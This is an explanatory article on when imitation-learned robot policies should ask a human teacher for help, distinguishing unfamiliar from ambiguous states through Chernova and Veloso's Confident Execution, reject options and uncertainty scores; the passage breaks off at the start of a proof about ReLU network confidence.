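# Unfamiliar states and ambiguous states: when a learned policy should ask a person for help

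## Two ways a learned policy can be unsure

A policy is a rule that maps an agent's situation to an action. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but in robotics they often use imitation learning. A person performs the task, a computer records what the person did in each situation, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those choices. The fitted rule outputs an action in every situation, even where the examples give no reason to prefer that action to any other. Designers therefore sometimes add a second rule that decides when the system should stop acting alone and make a help request, which asks a person for an action, an answer or a takeover.

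Two different conditions can justify a request for help. The current situation may be unlike any example the policy learned from, or it may closely resemble several examples in which the person did different things. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, built both conditions into an algorithm for teaching robots, and their test problem is a convenient way to introduce the terms.

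The learner is a simulated car on a busy highway. It travels at a fixed 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, and it can stay in its lane, shift left or shift right. The policy's input is the state, a description of the present situation. Here the state is four numbers: the current lane and the distance to the nearest car in each of the three driving lanes, which is negative if that car is behind. A demonstration pairs one state with the action the teacher chose there. The policy is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, here the three actions. It returns its preferred action and a score, the classifier confidence, which people often read as a probability.

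A learned policy can be unsure because a state is unfamiliar, meaning far from every demonstration, or because it is ambiguous, meaning close to demonstrations whose actions disagree. Any policy has to generalise to some extent, since nobody can demonstrate every traffic pattern. Generalisation becomes harmful over-generalisation when the policy confidently applies a learned action in a state too different from the demonstrations to justify it.

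### Ten demonstrations on a line

In a simplified example, the car's state is one number, the distance in metres to the nearest car ahead in its lane, and the teacher has given ten demonstrations. The teacher shifted left at distances of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 13 metres and stayed in lane at 12, 15, 17, 19 and 21 metres.

Two measurements describe any new state. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new state to the most similar demonstration. The share of agreeing neighbours is the fraction of the k nearest demonstrations (four in this example) that carry the most common label among them.

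If the nearest car is 12.5 metres ahead, the closest demonstrations, at 12 and 13 metres, are half a metre away. The four nearest are 10 (left), 12 (stay), 13 (left) and 15 (stay), so the share is 2/4. If the nearest car is instead 20 metres behind, at −20, the closest demonstration, at 4 metres, is 24 metres away, while the demonstrations lie on average 1.8 metres from their nearest neighbour. Yet the four nearest labels are all "left", a share of 4/4. "Left" is wrong here because the car behind is slower and dropping back, so there is no reason to leave the lane.

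Distance and agreement can vary independently, which gives four combinations. For the last row of the table, the six demonstrations from 8 to 17 metres were removed to create a gap in the data.

| Combination | Nearest car | Nearest-neighbour distance | Four nearest labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, agreeing | 18 m ahead | 1 m | 4 stay | 4/4 |
| Far, agreeing | 20 m behind | 24 m | 4 left | 4/4 |
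| Near, conflicting | 12.5 m ahead | 0.5 m | 2 left, 2 stay | 2/4 |
| Far, conflicting | 12.5 m ahead, six demonstrations deleted | 6.5 m | 2 left, 2 stay | 2/4 |

### What one more label would do

At 18 metres, the teacher would almost certainly give another "stay" label, which would take a few seconds and leave the policy unchanged.

A single label at −20 is very informative, though the policy may not use it well. Suppose the teacher answers "stay". The nearest-neighbour distance at −20 falls to zero, so the policy no longer flags the state as unfamiliar, but a plain vote of the four nearest demonstrations still wrongly favours "left" by three to one. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) reviews remedies that include weighting each neighbour by the inverse of its distance. With those weights, "stay" wins outright at −20 and still gets 89% of the vote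 at −19.

It also matters which states the labels come from. A thousand more demonstrations between 4 and 21 metres would give the policy no information about −20. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general point with an example that has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example sits at 0, where the labels are coin flips, while the label at 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect at 0. A single label at 1 reveals the bit, which no amount of data at 0 can do. Young also shows that if a small fraction of ordinary samples does land in the neglected region, sampling reveals almost nothing about it until the total number of samples approaches the inverse of that fraction. For a state that turns up once in 100,000 samples, the policy would need about 100,000 samples, or a few questions to the teacher when it reaches that state.

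At 12.5 metres, with all ten demonstrations in place, one more label turns a two–two split into three–two. Whether further labels would help depends on why the labels conflict. Chernova and Veloso name three causes: a teacher who performs the task inconsistently, sensor noise, and a mismatch between what the teacher can see and what the agent senses. Suppose the teacher stayed in lane at 12 metres because another car was alongside on the left. The one-number state omits that car, so more labels would not resolve the conflict, but adding the left-lane distance to the state would. If the cause is sensor noise, more labels give a better estimate of the proportions but do not remove the overlap. If both actions were equally good, there was little reason to ask.

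The conflict in the table's last row has a different cause. The four remaining demonstrations are consistent with each other and fit a teacher who switches from "left" to "stay" somewhere between 6 and 19 metres. The vote splits only because the query falls midway. One label at 12.5 metres halves the range where the switch could be, and the next label halves it again. Labels quickly reduce the uncertainty here, at least until the questions reach a region where the teacher really is inconsistent and the state is therefore ambiguous rather than unfamiliar.

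### How a running policy leaves its demonstrations behind

Unfamiliar states matter because each action changes the next state, so a small error can put the car in a situation its teacher never met. A slightly late lane change leaves it closer to the vehicle ahead than the teacher ever came, and the policy must choose its next action with less training data to guide it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of current robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations absent from the training data. The survey treats this drift separately from the problem of several valid behaviours under similar conditions, much as this section separates unfamiliar states from ambiguous ones.

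Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the drift can get. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε on the states its teacher visits, and runs for T steps. If errors didn't affect later states, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average. In the worst case, a mistake at step t leads to states where the policy also errs at all T − t remaining steps. Adding up ε(T − t) over the run gives roughly T²ε/2, and the theorem's upper bound is T²ε. For example, a policy that errs once in a thousand decisions and makes five decisions a second would average 0.1 mistakes over 20 seconds, or 100 steps, if errors didn't compound. With worst-case compounding it would average about five, and the bound allows ten.

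That is the worst case, and a policy that can get back on course within a few steps does far better. The standard solution also uses help from a person. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which runs the learned policy, has the teacher label the states it reached, adds those labels to the training set, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T.

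In later theory, the danger depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that with discrete choices, such as the highway car's three actions, compounding is at most polynomial in the number of steps, and a suitable training objective can sometimes remove it. With continuous actions, such as the motor commands of a robot arm, they prove that the error of smooth, deterministic policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps small disturbances on its own. In their proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two possible systems it is controlling, and imitating the teacher closely in one destabilises the other. The proof does not apply to policies that commit to short sequences of actions or sample from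 a richer distribution of actions, or to simple imitation when the teacher's demonstrations are spread widely enough.

### Reject options in pattern recognition

The question of when to withhold a decision is older than robot learning. In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may reject an input, for instance by passing a badly printed character to a clerk. Let p be the probability of the most likely class. Deciding for that class costs (1 − p) times the cost of an error, on average, while rejecting costs a fixed amount. Rejecting is therefore cheaper whenever

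p < 1 − t, where t = (cost of a reject) / (cost of an error).

This is Chow's rule. If a wrong lane change is ten times as bad as interrupting the teacher, t is 0.1 and the car should ask whenever p is below 0.9. With only two actions, p is never below one half, so the car never asks if asking is at least half as bad as an error. Chow showed that no other rule with the same error rate asks less often. That result assumes the true probabilities are known, and Dalitz reports that it can fail when an engineer has to estimate them from data.

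We can apply the rule to the line of demonstrations by using the share of agreeing neighbours in place of p. At 12.5 metres the share is 0.5, so the car asks for help. At 18 metres the share is 1, and the car correctly carries on. At −20 metres the share is also 1, so the car shifts left without asking, even though it has already passed the vehicle it is trying to avoid.

Chow assumed that all the classes and their probabilities were known, in which case ambiguity is the only reason to reject. The class probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot represent "none of the above". Adding an "unknown" class does not help, because the training data cannot show how unknown inputs are distributed. Dubuisson and Masson (1993) therefore named Chow's version the ambiguity reject and added a distance reject, which withholds a decision when the input lies too far from the training examples. They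 measured this as the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. That distance is 1.5 metres for the state at 12.5 and 27 metres for the state at −20. Later authors often call the distance reject novelty rejection.

Both measures are needed because the share of agreeing neighbours converges on the true class probability only as examples become so plentiful that the distance to the nearest one shrinks to zero. A large distance is therefore a sign that the share should not be treated as a probability. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, extend the point to whole families of models. Ordinary classifiers such as decision trees and logistic regression learn how labels depend on inputs, which supports ambiguity rejection, but they learn little about which inputs are common, which novelty rejection requires.

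Conformal prediction, a modern technique, yields both rejections from a single calculation. It outputs a set of labels instead of one, using a threshold chosen from known examples so that a specified error rate holds for new cases of the same kind. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, read an empty set as novelty and a two-label set as ambiguity. With the ten demonstrations, a 10% error rate, and each label scored by the distance to the nearest demonstration with that label, the set contains only "stay" at 18 metres, both labels at 12.5, and neither at −20. The result depends on the choice of score, because a score based on the neighbours' votes would return a confident "left" at −20, even though that state is unfamiliar.

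### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers now more often classify uncertainty by whether more information would remove it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because it comes from missing knowledge that a dictionary would supply. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, because no further information would remove it before the flip.

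Ambiguous states correspond roughly to aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar states to epistemic uncertainty, but the match isn't exact. The uncertainty at 12.5 metres was aleatoric only while the state left out the neighbouring lane. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two terms have meaning only relative to a fixed description of the problem. Adding a feature can separate overlapping classes, but it also spreads the same examples over a larger space, so more states become unfamiliar. Conflict near the data can also come from a model too simple to follow the true boundary. Hendrickx and colleagues count that as ambiguity, although the uncertainty is epistemic. Small samples make the distinction harder still. A teacher who stays in lane nine times out of ten would still produce a two–two split in about one in twenty sets of four labels, so a split vote is weak evidence that the teacher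 is undecided.

The term "epistemic uncertainty" fits unfamiliar states no better. Textbooks commonly define it as the uncertainty that more training data removes, but in Young's construction more data of the same kind removes none of it. For a help request, the practical question is only whether a label from this person, in this state, would change what the policy ought to do.

The same confusion affects ensemble disagreement, a popular measure of uncertainty based on how much the outputs of several models trained on the same task differ for one state. Hendrickx and colleagues describe it as a sign of ambiguity, while much of the deep-learning literature uses it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that it can fail as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty in two ways. Under one kind of training, the models end up giving identical outputs for an input that the training data gives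 no information about. Under another, their outputs differ because of their random initialisation, by an amount that depends on a training setting.

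## A simulated car that asks its teacher: Confident Execution

In Chernova and Veloso's Confident Execution, the agent compares the nearest-neighbour distance with one threshold to catch unfamiliar states, and the classifier confidence with another to catch ambiguous ones. It acts alone only if the state passes both tests. Otherwise it stops and asks the teacher. A companion procedure, Corrective Demonstration, lets the teacher correct a mistake after the agent has made it, and the two together form Confidence-Based Autonomy. In *ASkDAgger*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) call the algorithm seminal and list more than a dozen related methods, most of which use some other measurement to decide when to ask.

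### One pass through the loop

The agent begins with no demonstrations, a confidence threshold of infinity and a distance threshold of zero. It then repeats these steps:

1. If the last action is still running, wait.
2. Otherwise, read the sensors to get the present state, find the distance to the most similar demonstration, and run the classifier to get a preferred action and its confidence.
3. If the confidence is above its threshold and the distance is below its threshold, carry out the preferred action.
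4. If either test fails, stop and ask the teacher for a demonstration.
5. When the teacher answers, add the state and the teacher's action to the training set, retrain the classifier, recalculate the thresholds and carry out the teacher's action.

The confidence threshold starts at infinity and the distance threshold at zero, and either value alone would make the agent ask for help in every state. The teacher therefore controls the agent completely until there is some data for calculating real thresholds. After that, requests quickly become less frequent. In a later beacon-finding task, Chernova (2009), in her doctoral thesis *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, found that the robots soon chose 80–90% of their actions alone and spent the rest of the training on rarer states.

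While it waits for an answer, the agent keeps reading its sensors. If the teacher takes a few seconds, the algorithm pairs the answer with the latest state, because that is probably the one the teacher was looking at. If the surroundings change so that the new state passes both tests, the agent carries on without an answer.

The teacher also needs to know what the robot can sense, because a mismatch between what the teacher perceives and what the robot senses is one cause of conflicting labels. Chernova's interface therefore displays the robot's state next to the list of available actions, with the classifier's choice shown as a suggestion. To draw attention to a request, her four-legged AIBO lights up LEDs on its head and back, and her humanoid QRIO opens its arms and asks aloud what it should do.

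The agent asks while it is acting, so the new labels come from states its own policy led it into. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, describes this as an attempt to learn under the learner's own distribution of states. DAgger has the same purpose but gives the teacher many more states to label.

### Three times the average distance

The distance threshold depends on how tightly the demonstrations are packed:

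distance threshold = 3 × (average distance from a demonstration to its nearest neighbour)

In the earlier example with ten demonstrations on a line, the average is 1.8 metres, so the threshold is 5.4 metres. The states at 18 and 12.5 metres pass easily. The state at −20 metres is 24 metres from the nearest demonstration, so it fails and the car asks for help instead of shifting left.

With six demonstrations removed to leave a gap, the average is 2 metres and the threshold is 6 metres. The state at 12.5 metres is now 6.5 metres from the data, so it narrowly fails. It would pass if the multiplier were four instead of three. Chernova and Veloso used three in all their trials and give no results for other values.

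A classifier can be confident in a state unlike any in its training data, so checking for low confidence can miss unfamiliar states. Chernova and Veloso illustrate this with a set of demonstrations that form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers would be most confident in the middle of the ring, where there is no data. For example, a single Gaussian, or bell-shaped distribution, fitted to points spread evenly around a circle peaks at the centre, where its density is 2.7 times as high as on the circle.

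The distance test can detect this if the demonstrations are dense enough. With 30 demonstrations spaced evenly on a circle of radius 10, neighbours are about 2.1 apart, so the threshold is 6.3 and the centre, 10 away, counts as unfamiliar. With only 12, neighbours are 5.2 apart, the threshold rises to 15.5, and the agent treats the empty centre as familiar.

A less obvious weakness of the average is that one distant demonstration can raise the threshold enough to stop the car from asking in other states. If the car on the line asks at −20 and the teacher answers "stay", the new demonstration is 24 metres from its nearest neighbour. It raises the average from 1.8 to 3.8 metres and the threshold from 5.4 to 11.5. A car 3 metres behind, at −3, is 7 metres from the nearest demonstration, so that state failed the distance test before the answer but passes it afterwards. Its four nearest neighbours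 are still all labelled "left", so after an answer of "stay" the car would shift left there without asking.

This is mostly a problem for small data sets. Among 300 demonstrations with the same spacing, one remote point would raise the threshold only from 5.4 to 5.6 metres. Near-duplicates lower the threshold. If the teacher repeated each of the ten demonstrations exactly, every nearest-neighbour distance would be zero, which would make the threshold zero, and the car would ask in whatever state came next. An answer at 18 metres, 1 metre from the nearest demonstration, would raise the threshold to only 0.14 metres, so the car would still ask almost everywhere.

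The scale of the features also matters, because the algorithm uses ordinary Euclidean distance. The highway car's state combines a lane number with distances that run from −25 to 25. Unless an engineer rescales the features, moving over one lane counts only as much as a one-unit change in the gap to another car.

### A confidence threshold for each boundary

Earlier systems that asked for help when confidence was low used a single hand-chosen threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.25, which can be good enough for a simple task. Chernova taught an AIBO to walk round a maze of corridors using three distance readings, four actions and one fixed threshold. The robot needed 53 demonstrations over five laps, then completed ten more laps correctly on its own.

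Chernova and Veloso give three examples where a fixed threshold fails:

- **The threshold is too strict.** The demonstrations of two actions are completely separate and the classifier gets every one right, yet 28% of them fall below the threshold. The agent would ask many questions to which it already had the answer.
- **The threshold is too lax.** The demonstrations overlap, and the agent acts confidently in the middle region, where it cannot tell which action is right.
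- **The actions need different thresholds.** Demonstrations of the two actions are distributed very differently. A value that suits one action puts 42% of the other's demonstrations in the low-confidence region.

Raising the threshold helps with overlap but produces more pointless questions elsewhere. Their solution is to calculate a threshold for each decision boundary, meaning the edge of a region that the classifier assigns to one action. They hold back some of the demonstrations, train the classifier on the rest, and see which of the held-out points it gets wrong. Then

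confidence threshold for a boundary = average confidence of the held-out points that this boundary misclassified

The reasoning is that if the classifier was wrong at a given confidence level, it will probably be wrong again at that level or below. A boundary with no errors gets a threshold of zero.

We can try this on the line, again using the share of agreeing neighbours as the confidence score. As there are only ten demonstrations, we hold out each one in turn and predict its action by a vote of its four nearest neighbours. Eight of the predictions are right. The demonstration at 12 metres, a "stay", gets three votes out of four for "left", and the one at 13 metres, a "left", gets three out of four for "stay". Each action is therefore wrongly predicted once, with a confidence of 0.75. The car may act alone only when its confidence is above 0.75, which means all four neighbours must agree.

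| Nearest car | Distance | Distance threshold | Share | Confidence threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m ahead | 1 m | 5.4 m | 1.00 | 0.75 | Stay in lane |
| 12.5 m ahead | 0.5 m | 5.4 m | 0.50 | 0.75 | Ask: ambiguous |
| 20 m behind | 24 m | 5.4 m | 1.00 | 0.75 | Ask: unfamiliar |

The decisions are sensible, but the car is overcautious with so little data. It asks everywhere between 8 and 17 metres, although the teacher's labels overlap only between 12 and 13.

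Averaging matters more when there are several errors. Suppose a larger held-out set contains three points that the classifier wrongly labelled "left", with confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. The threshold for "left" is their average, 0.65. The car asks for help in a state scored at 0.60, but in a state just like the one misclassified at 0.80, it shifts left without asking. Unless all the errors have the same score, at least one is above the average, so the rule lets through some errors of a kind already found in the held-out data.

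Chernova and Veloso chose the average to avoid overfitting to noisy data, and note that a designer who wants more caution could base the threshold on the maximum or the standard deviation. On the line, once the teacher has answered "stay" at −20, all four neighbours of that demonstration vote "left" when it is held out, which is an error with a confidence of 1. If the threshold were the maximum, the car could never again shift left without asking. The average of 0.75 and 1 is 0.875, so the car can still act when all four neighbours agree.

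A threshold of zero can also be unreliable, because a boundary may have no errors on the held-out points by luck. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time when it chooses "right", ten held-out points with that label will contain no error about 35% of the time. The confidence test then never stops the car from shifting right, so only the distance test can.

The new rule removed the pointless questions in the two examples where the actions were separable. In the third, it placed the overlap inside a low-confidence region. Chernova and Veloso also tried the rule with four types of classifier on one data set. All four classified 98.5–99.1% of the points correctly and left 0.8–1.4% for the teacher. Three were confidently wrong on 0.1% of points, and the fourth, a Gaussian mixture model, on 0.4%.

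The thresholds ranged from −69 to 335 because some classifiers return scores that are not probabilities. Chow's rule could not use such scores directly, because it compares a probability with the burden of asking relative to the harm of a mistake. Neither threshold here accounts for that burden or harm, so a car that risks a crash would ask as often as one that risks a scratched bumper.

### What happened on the highway

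The main experiment uses the highway task, which has a four-number state and three actions. The road has three traffic lanes and a shoulder on each side, and the car may use the shoulders to overtake. The car can't brake, so it has to steer around slower traffic. Its distance readings contain added noise. Even with distances rounded to whole numbers, there are more than 600,000 possible states.

The policy uses one Gaussian mixture model per action, which represents that action's demonstrations as bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster has its own confidence threshold. A learner starting from nothing would have interrupted the teacher almost constantly, so Chernova and Veloso began with about 60 seconds of uninterrupted driving, which gave 300 demonstrations. The car then retrained after every ten new demonstrations instead of after each one.

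They compared five ways of choosing the remaining demonstrations. In the teacher-guided version, the teacher watched the car drive and then demonstrated whatever she thought would help. Two versions used Confident Execution, one with a single hand-picked threshold (the best of several they tried) and one with a threshold for each boundary. The fourth used only the teacher's corrections, and the fifth was the full algorithm. In each test, the car drove 1,000 steps (200 seconds at normal speed) on a stretch of road it had not trained on. The collision rate is the percentage of those steps in which it was touching another car.

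| Method | Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations used | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided | Teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Confident Execution, single threshold | Car | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Confident Execution, multiple thresholds | Car | 504 | 1.9% |
| Corrective Demonstration only | Teacher, after mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Full Confidence-Based Autonomy | Both | 703 | 0% |

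For comparison, the teacher had no collisions, and a car that stayed in the middle lane and hit every car in its way would score 30%. All five policies learned lane preferences similar to the teacher's.

The clearest result is that the car asked fewer questions with multiple thresholds than with one. The totals include the 300 demonstrations that every method started with, so the car with a single threshold needed another 708 and the car with multiple thresholds needed only 204. The number of clusters varied between 9 and 41 during training, so nobody could realistically have set those thresholds by hand.

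The teacher was surprisingly bad at guessing what the car needed. After 500 demonstrations, the car had learned to drive on the empty left shoulder, where it had few collisions. After another hundred, it preferred the centre lane but had not learned to avoid the cars there. Its collision rate was 38.8%, higher than if it had just driven straight ahead. The teacher also had no clear signal that training was complete, and stopped when she saw no further improvement.

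The differences in collision rate among the first three methods are less convincing. The gap between 2.7% and 1.9% is eight steps out of 1,000, or less than two seconds of contact, and could come from one or two bumps. Chernova and Veloso give one figure for each method and don't report how much it would vary if they repeated the training. The two zeros are more persuasive because the test road was new to the car, but the methods also had different stopping rules. Training with Confident Execution ended when the car no longer requested help, whereas the full algorithm also required it to drive without collisions.

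### Errors the car was sure about

Most of the collisions that remained after Confident Execution happened when the car merged too close to another vehicle and touched its bumper. The car had chosen those actions with high confidence, so it did not ask for a demonstration. More practice would not have helped, because the algorithm retrains and recalculates its thresholds only when it receives a new demonstration. Once every state the car visits passes both tests, it stops learning and keeps making whatever errors remain.

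An ordinary demonstration from the teacher is also poorly suited to the problem. By the time the bumpers touch, the car has already made the decision that caused the collision, and a label for the present state doesn't show what it should have done earlier. The teacher could try to recreate the earlier state, but Chernova points out that this is hard with a real robot, noisy sensors and moving surroundings.

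Corrective Demonstration avoids this problem by storing the state in which the agent chose its action. If the teacher supplies a different action while the chosen one is still running, the algorithm pairs the new action with the stored state, adds the pair to the training set and retrains. For example, if the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead, the teacher can indicate that the car should have moved into the passing lane instead of continuing forward. The algorithm learns both that the old action was wrong and which action was right.

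A correction can also make the agent ask more. On the line, the label at −20 had made the car confidently shift left at −3. Suppose the teacher corrects that to "stay". Of the four demonstrations nearest to −3, the closest is now labelled "stay" and the other three "left", so the share for "left" falls from 1 to 0.75. Holding out each demonstration again gives three errors for "left", with confidences of 0.75, 0.75 and 1, and a threshold of 0.83. Because 0.75 is below that threshold, the car will ask for help if it meets the same state again. It will need at least one more label before it stays in lane there by itself.

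In the full algorithm, the car's own requests produced 83% of the demonstrations, most of them in the first few minutes, when nearly everything was new. Corrections made up 73% of the last hundred demonstrations. Training took about an hour and a half.

Although corrections alone reach 0% with fewer demonstrations, letting the car ask for help prevents some collisions during training, because the teacher can correct a mistake only after the car makes it. The car had 278 collisions during training with corrections only and 188 with the full algorithm. The full algorithm used 156 more demonstrations to avoid those 90 collisions, or about 1.7 per collision. The extra demonstrations aren't worth it in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, but they would be well worth it on a real road. Chernova and Veloso suggest that a designer could adjust this trade-off by making the thresholds stricter or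 looser. Using corrections alone is the extreme case in which every state counts as confident.

They also say that relying on corrections alone requires the teacher's constant attention. This is true, but the full algorithm requires it too. The requests made training safer, but the teacher still had to watch the car to catch the errors it made with high confidence. Without those corrections, the collision rate would presumably have stayed near 1.9%.

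The teacher must make a correction while the wrong action is still running. Once the action ends, the algorithm stores the state for the next decision, so a late key press would attach the label to the wrong state. Chernova and Veloso slowed the simulator from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could keep up in the corrections-only trial. Chernova also describes letting the wrong action finish, because interrupting a robot mid-movement could leave it unstable. A correction therefore prevents similar collisions later but cannot stop the current one.

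### Other tests of the design

The highway experiment cannot show whether the distance test was useful, because Chernova and Veloso never switched it off or ran it alone. The three methods that let the car ask differ in their confidence thresholds and in whether the teacher could make corrections. The confidence test may already have caught many unfamiliar states without the distance test, because the confidence of a Gaussian mixture model falls as a state moves away from the centre of a cluster. The argument for a separate distance test therefore rests on the ring example.

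Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, came close to testing the other half. They compared their own method with a version of Confident Execution that used the original rule for setting confidence thresholds. As they describe it, this version asks only when confidence is low, with no distance test and no corrections. The teachers were computer programs or known correct answers, so human inconsistency played no part.

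The results were mixed. In cart-pole, a standard problem in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, the algorithm learned quickly but then became confident, stopped asking and was left with a mediocre policy. The same thing happened in all five trials of a task of predicting the stress on each letter of a word. The algorithm did well in battles from the strategy game Wargus, where it kept improving and finished only slightly behind the authors' method. The authors tried several other ways of adjusting the threshold, but none worked across all their tasks. In a longer version of the paper from 2014, Judah, Fern and colleagues report that fixed thresholds were no better.

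We would expect these failures from a rule that stops updating when the car stops asking questions, with no teacher to point out confident errors. They don't count against the full algorithm, where corrections can restart learning, but they suggest that the thresholds are not a reliable way to decide when training is complete.

A distance test would have helped with the pole only up to a point. A fallen pole is an unfamiliar state for a learner whose teacher never drops it, so the test would lead to a request. But the cart cannot lift the pole again, so no answer from the teacher would help. A request in an unfamiliar state is useful only if the learner makes it while there is still a good action to take.

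Luijkx and colleagues have since addressed both the averaging rule and the robot's failure to ask when it is overconfident. When their robot asks for help, it also shows the teacher its plan, which the teacher accepts or rejects. The system learns from this how often the robot fails at each level of uncertainty, and adjusts the threshold to meet a target set by the user. One possible target is sensitivity, the share of failures that lead to a request. In the example with "left" errors at confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80, a threshold at the average catches two of the three, a sensitivity of 67%. If the user asked for 90%, the system would have to raise the threshold enough to catch all three. The robot also sometimes asks at random, so the teacher sees some of the plans it was confident about. Reviewing plans takes time, and they recommend the method for choices such as where to grasp an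 object, rather than for continuous control.

Neither test can help if the sensors misreport the state. In *Learning from Demonstration in Spatial Exploration*, Munoz, Ozgelen and Sklar (2011) built a simplified version of Confident Execution for an AIBO robot in a maze, with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.93. The robot explored without hitting anything as long as it only had to avoid objects within 400 millimetres. When they increased that distance, it mistook the floor for a wall, chose the wrong action and crashed. The policy cannot distinguish a misread floor from a familiar wall. The robot asked for help in both unknown and ambiguous states, but it used a single confidence score for both, based on comparing the current state with stored ones. Its distance threshold applied to the nearest obstacle, not the nearest demonstration.

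The highway results also depend on a single teacher, who was one of the authors and knew what sort of examples the classifier needed. A less consistent teacher would create more conflicting labels, and hence more requests. If two actions are equally good and the teacher picks between them arbitrarily, the requests may never end. Chernova and Veloso developed a separate extension for this problem.

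Finally, the agent must be able to stop while it waits, which Chernova and Veloso state as an assumption. The simulator froze the traffic during every request, but real traffic would keep moving. A car at 60 mph gains 9 to 18 metres every second on traffic moving at 20 to 40 mph, so if the teacher took two seconds to answer, the gap would shrink by 18 to 36 metres. The algorithm would detect the change because it keeps reading the state, but it has no action to take in the meantime. The assumption is reasonable for a robot standing in a corridor, but a car that cannot brake would need to ask early enough to receive the answer before it had to act, and neither threshold takes future states into account.

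## Handwritten digits: what confidence and distance each detect

The highway results did not show what the distance test and the confidence test each detect. Image classification is better suited to answering this because researchers can deliberately produce both kinds of difficult input. They can take unfamiliar images from a data set the classifier was not trained on and make ambiguous images by blending two familiar ones.

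In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers on both ambiguous and unfamiliar images, using MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. To make the ambiguous images, they used a network that compresses an image into a short code and can turn a code back into an image. They mixed the codes of two digits, such as a 4 and a 9, and turned the result into an image that could be either. They gave each blend several labels, drawn from the probabilities that existing classifiers assigned to it. The training set had 60,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The unfamiliar images showed clothes and shoes and came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection in the same format that the classifiers did not see during training.

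### Two scores for the same image

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Mukhoti and colleagues used a related measure, softmax entropy, which is −Σ p ln p over the classes. It is 0 when one digit has all the probability, 0.69 when two digits share it equally, and 2.30 when all ten do.

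Their second score measures familiarity. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, before computing the class scores. After training, they fitted one bell-shaped distribution per digit to the features of the training images. The density of these distributions at a new image's features is high if many training images have similar features and low if few do.

| Image | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
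|---|---|---|
| Clean digit | Low | High |
| Ambiguous digit | High | High |
| Clothing | Anything from low to high | Low |

Entropy separates clean digits from ambiguous ones, and density separates digits of both kinds from clothing. Neither score can replace the other. The next table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen item of clothing ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen digit. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

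| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, old design) | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with regularised features | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy gives the wrong order in about one comparison in six, whichever network computes it. Density is almost perfect in one network but worse than entropy in another, for a reason explained below under feature collapse.

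Mukhoti and colleagues therefore check density first. If it is low, the image is unfamiliar and the softmax probabilities are meaningless. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the image is clear or ambiguous. As in Confident Execution, either unfamiliarity or ambiguity can lead to a help request, but here the scores also show which one caused it.

The experiment makes the separation look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. Blends on which a set of existing classifiers disagreed strongly were removed before training because they tended to be junk. The remaining images were ambiguous but not strange, whereas a real robot will also meet states that are both.

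### Why one network's entropy is unreliable

Training a network only on digits does not determine its output for an image of a boot. Several networks trained on the same digits can give the same boot low, middling or high entropy, so a network that has never seen a boot may or may not be unsure about it.

Mukhoti and colleagues prove a version of this for ensembles. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction equals the average entropy of its members plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose the entropy of the averaged prediction is the same for a boot and a blurred digit, but the members disagree more about the boot. Then the members' average entropy must be lower for the boot, so at least one member is more certain about the boot than about the digit, and someone who trains a single network might get that one.

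Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty also wastes the teacher's time. Another experiment started with 20 labelled digits, and the system chose five more at a time from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one. Choosing images with low feature density raised accuracy to 70% after 240 labels. Choosing images with high softmax entropy never raised it above about 50%, because the system kept asking for labels on digits that had no single right answer. The difference was smaller when the pool contained only clean digits. The density method then needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and the entropy method needed 245.

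### Confidence far from the data

The boot is at least an image of the usual size and brightness. The problem is worse for inputs that are numerically far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% along almost any straight line away from the origin. Most image classifiers of the time were ReLU networks, which are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

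The proof has three steps:

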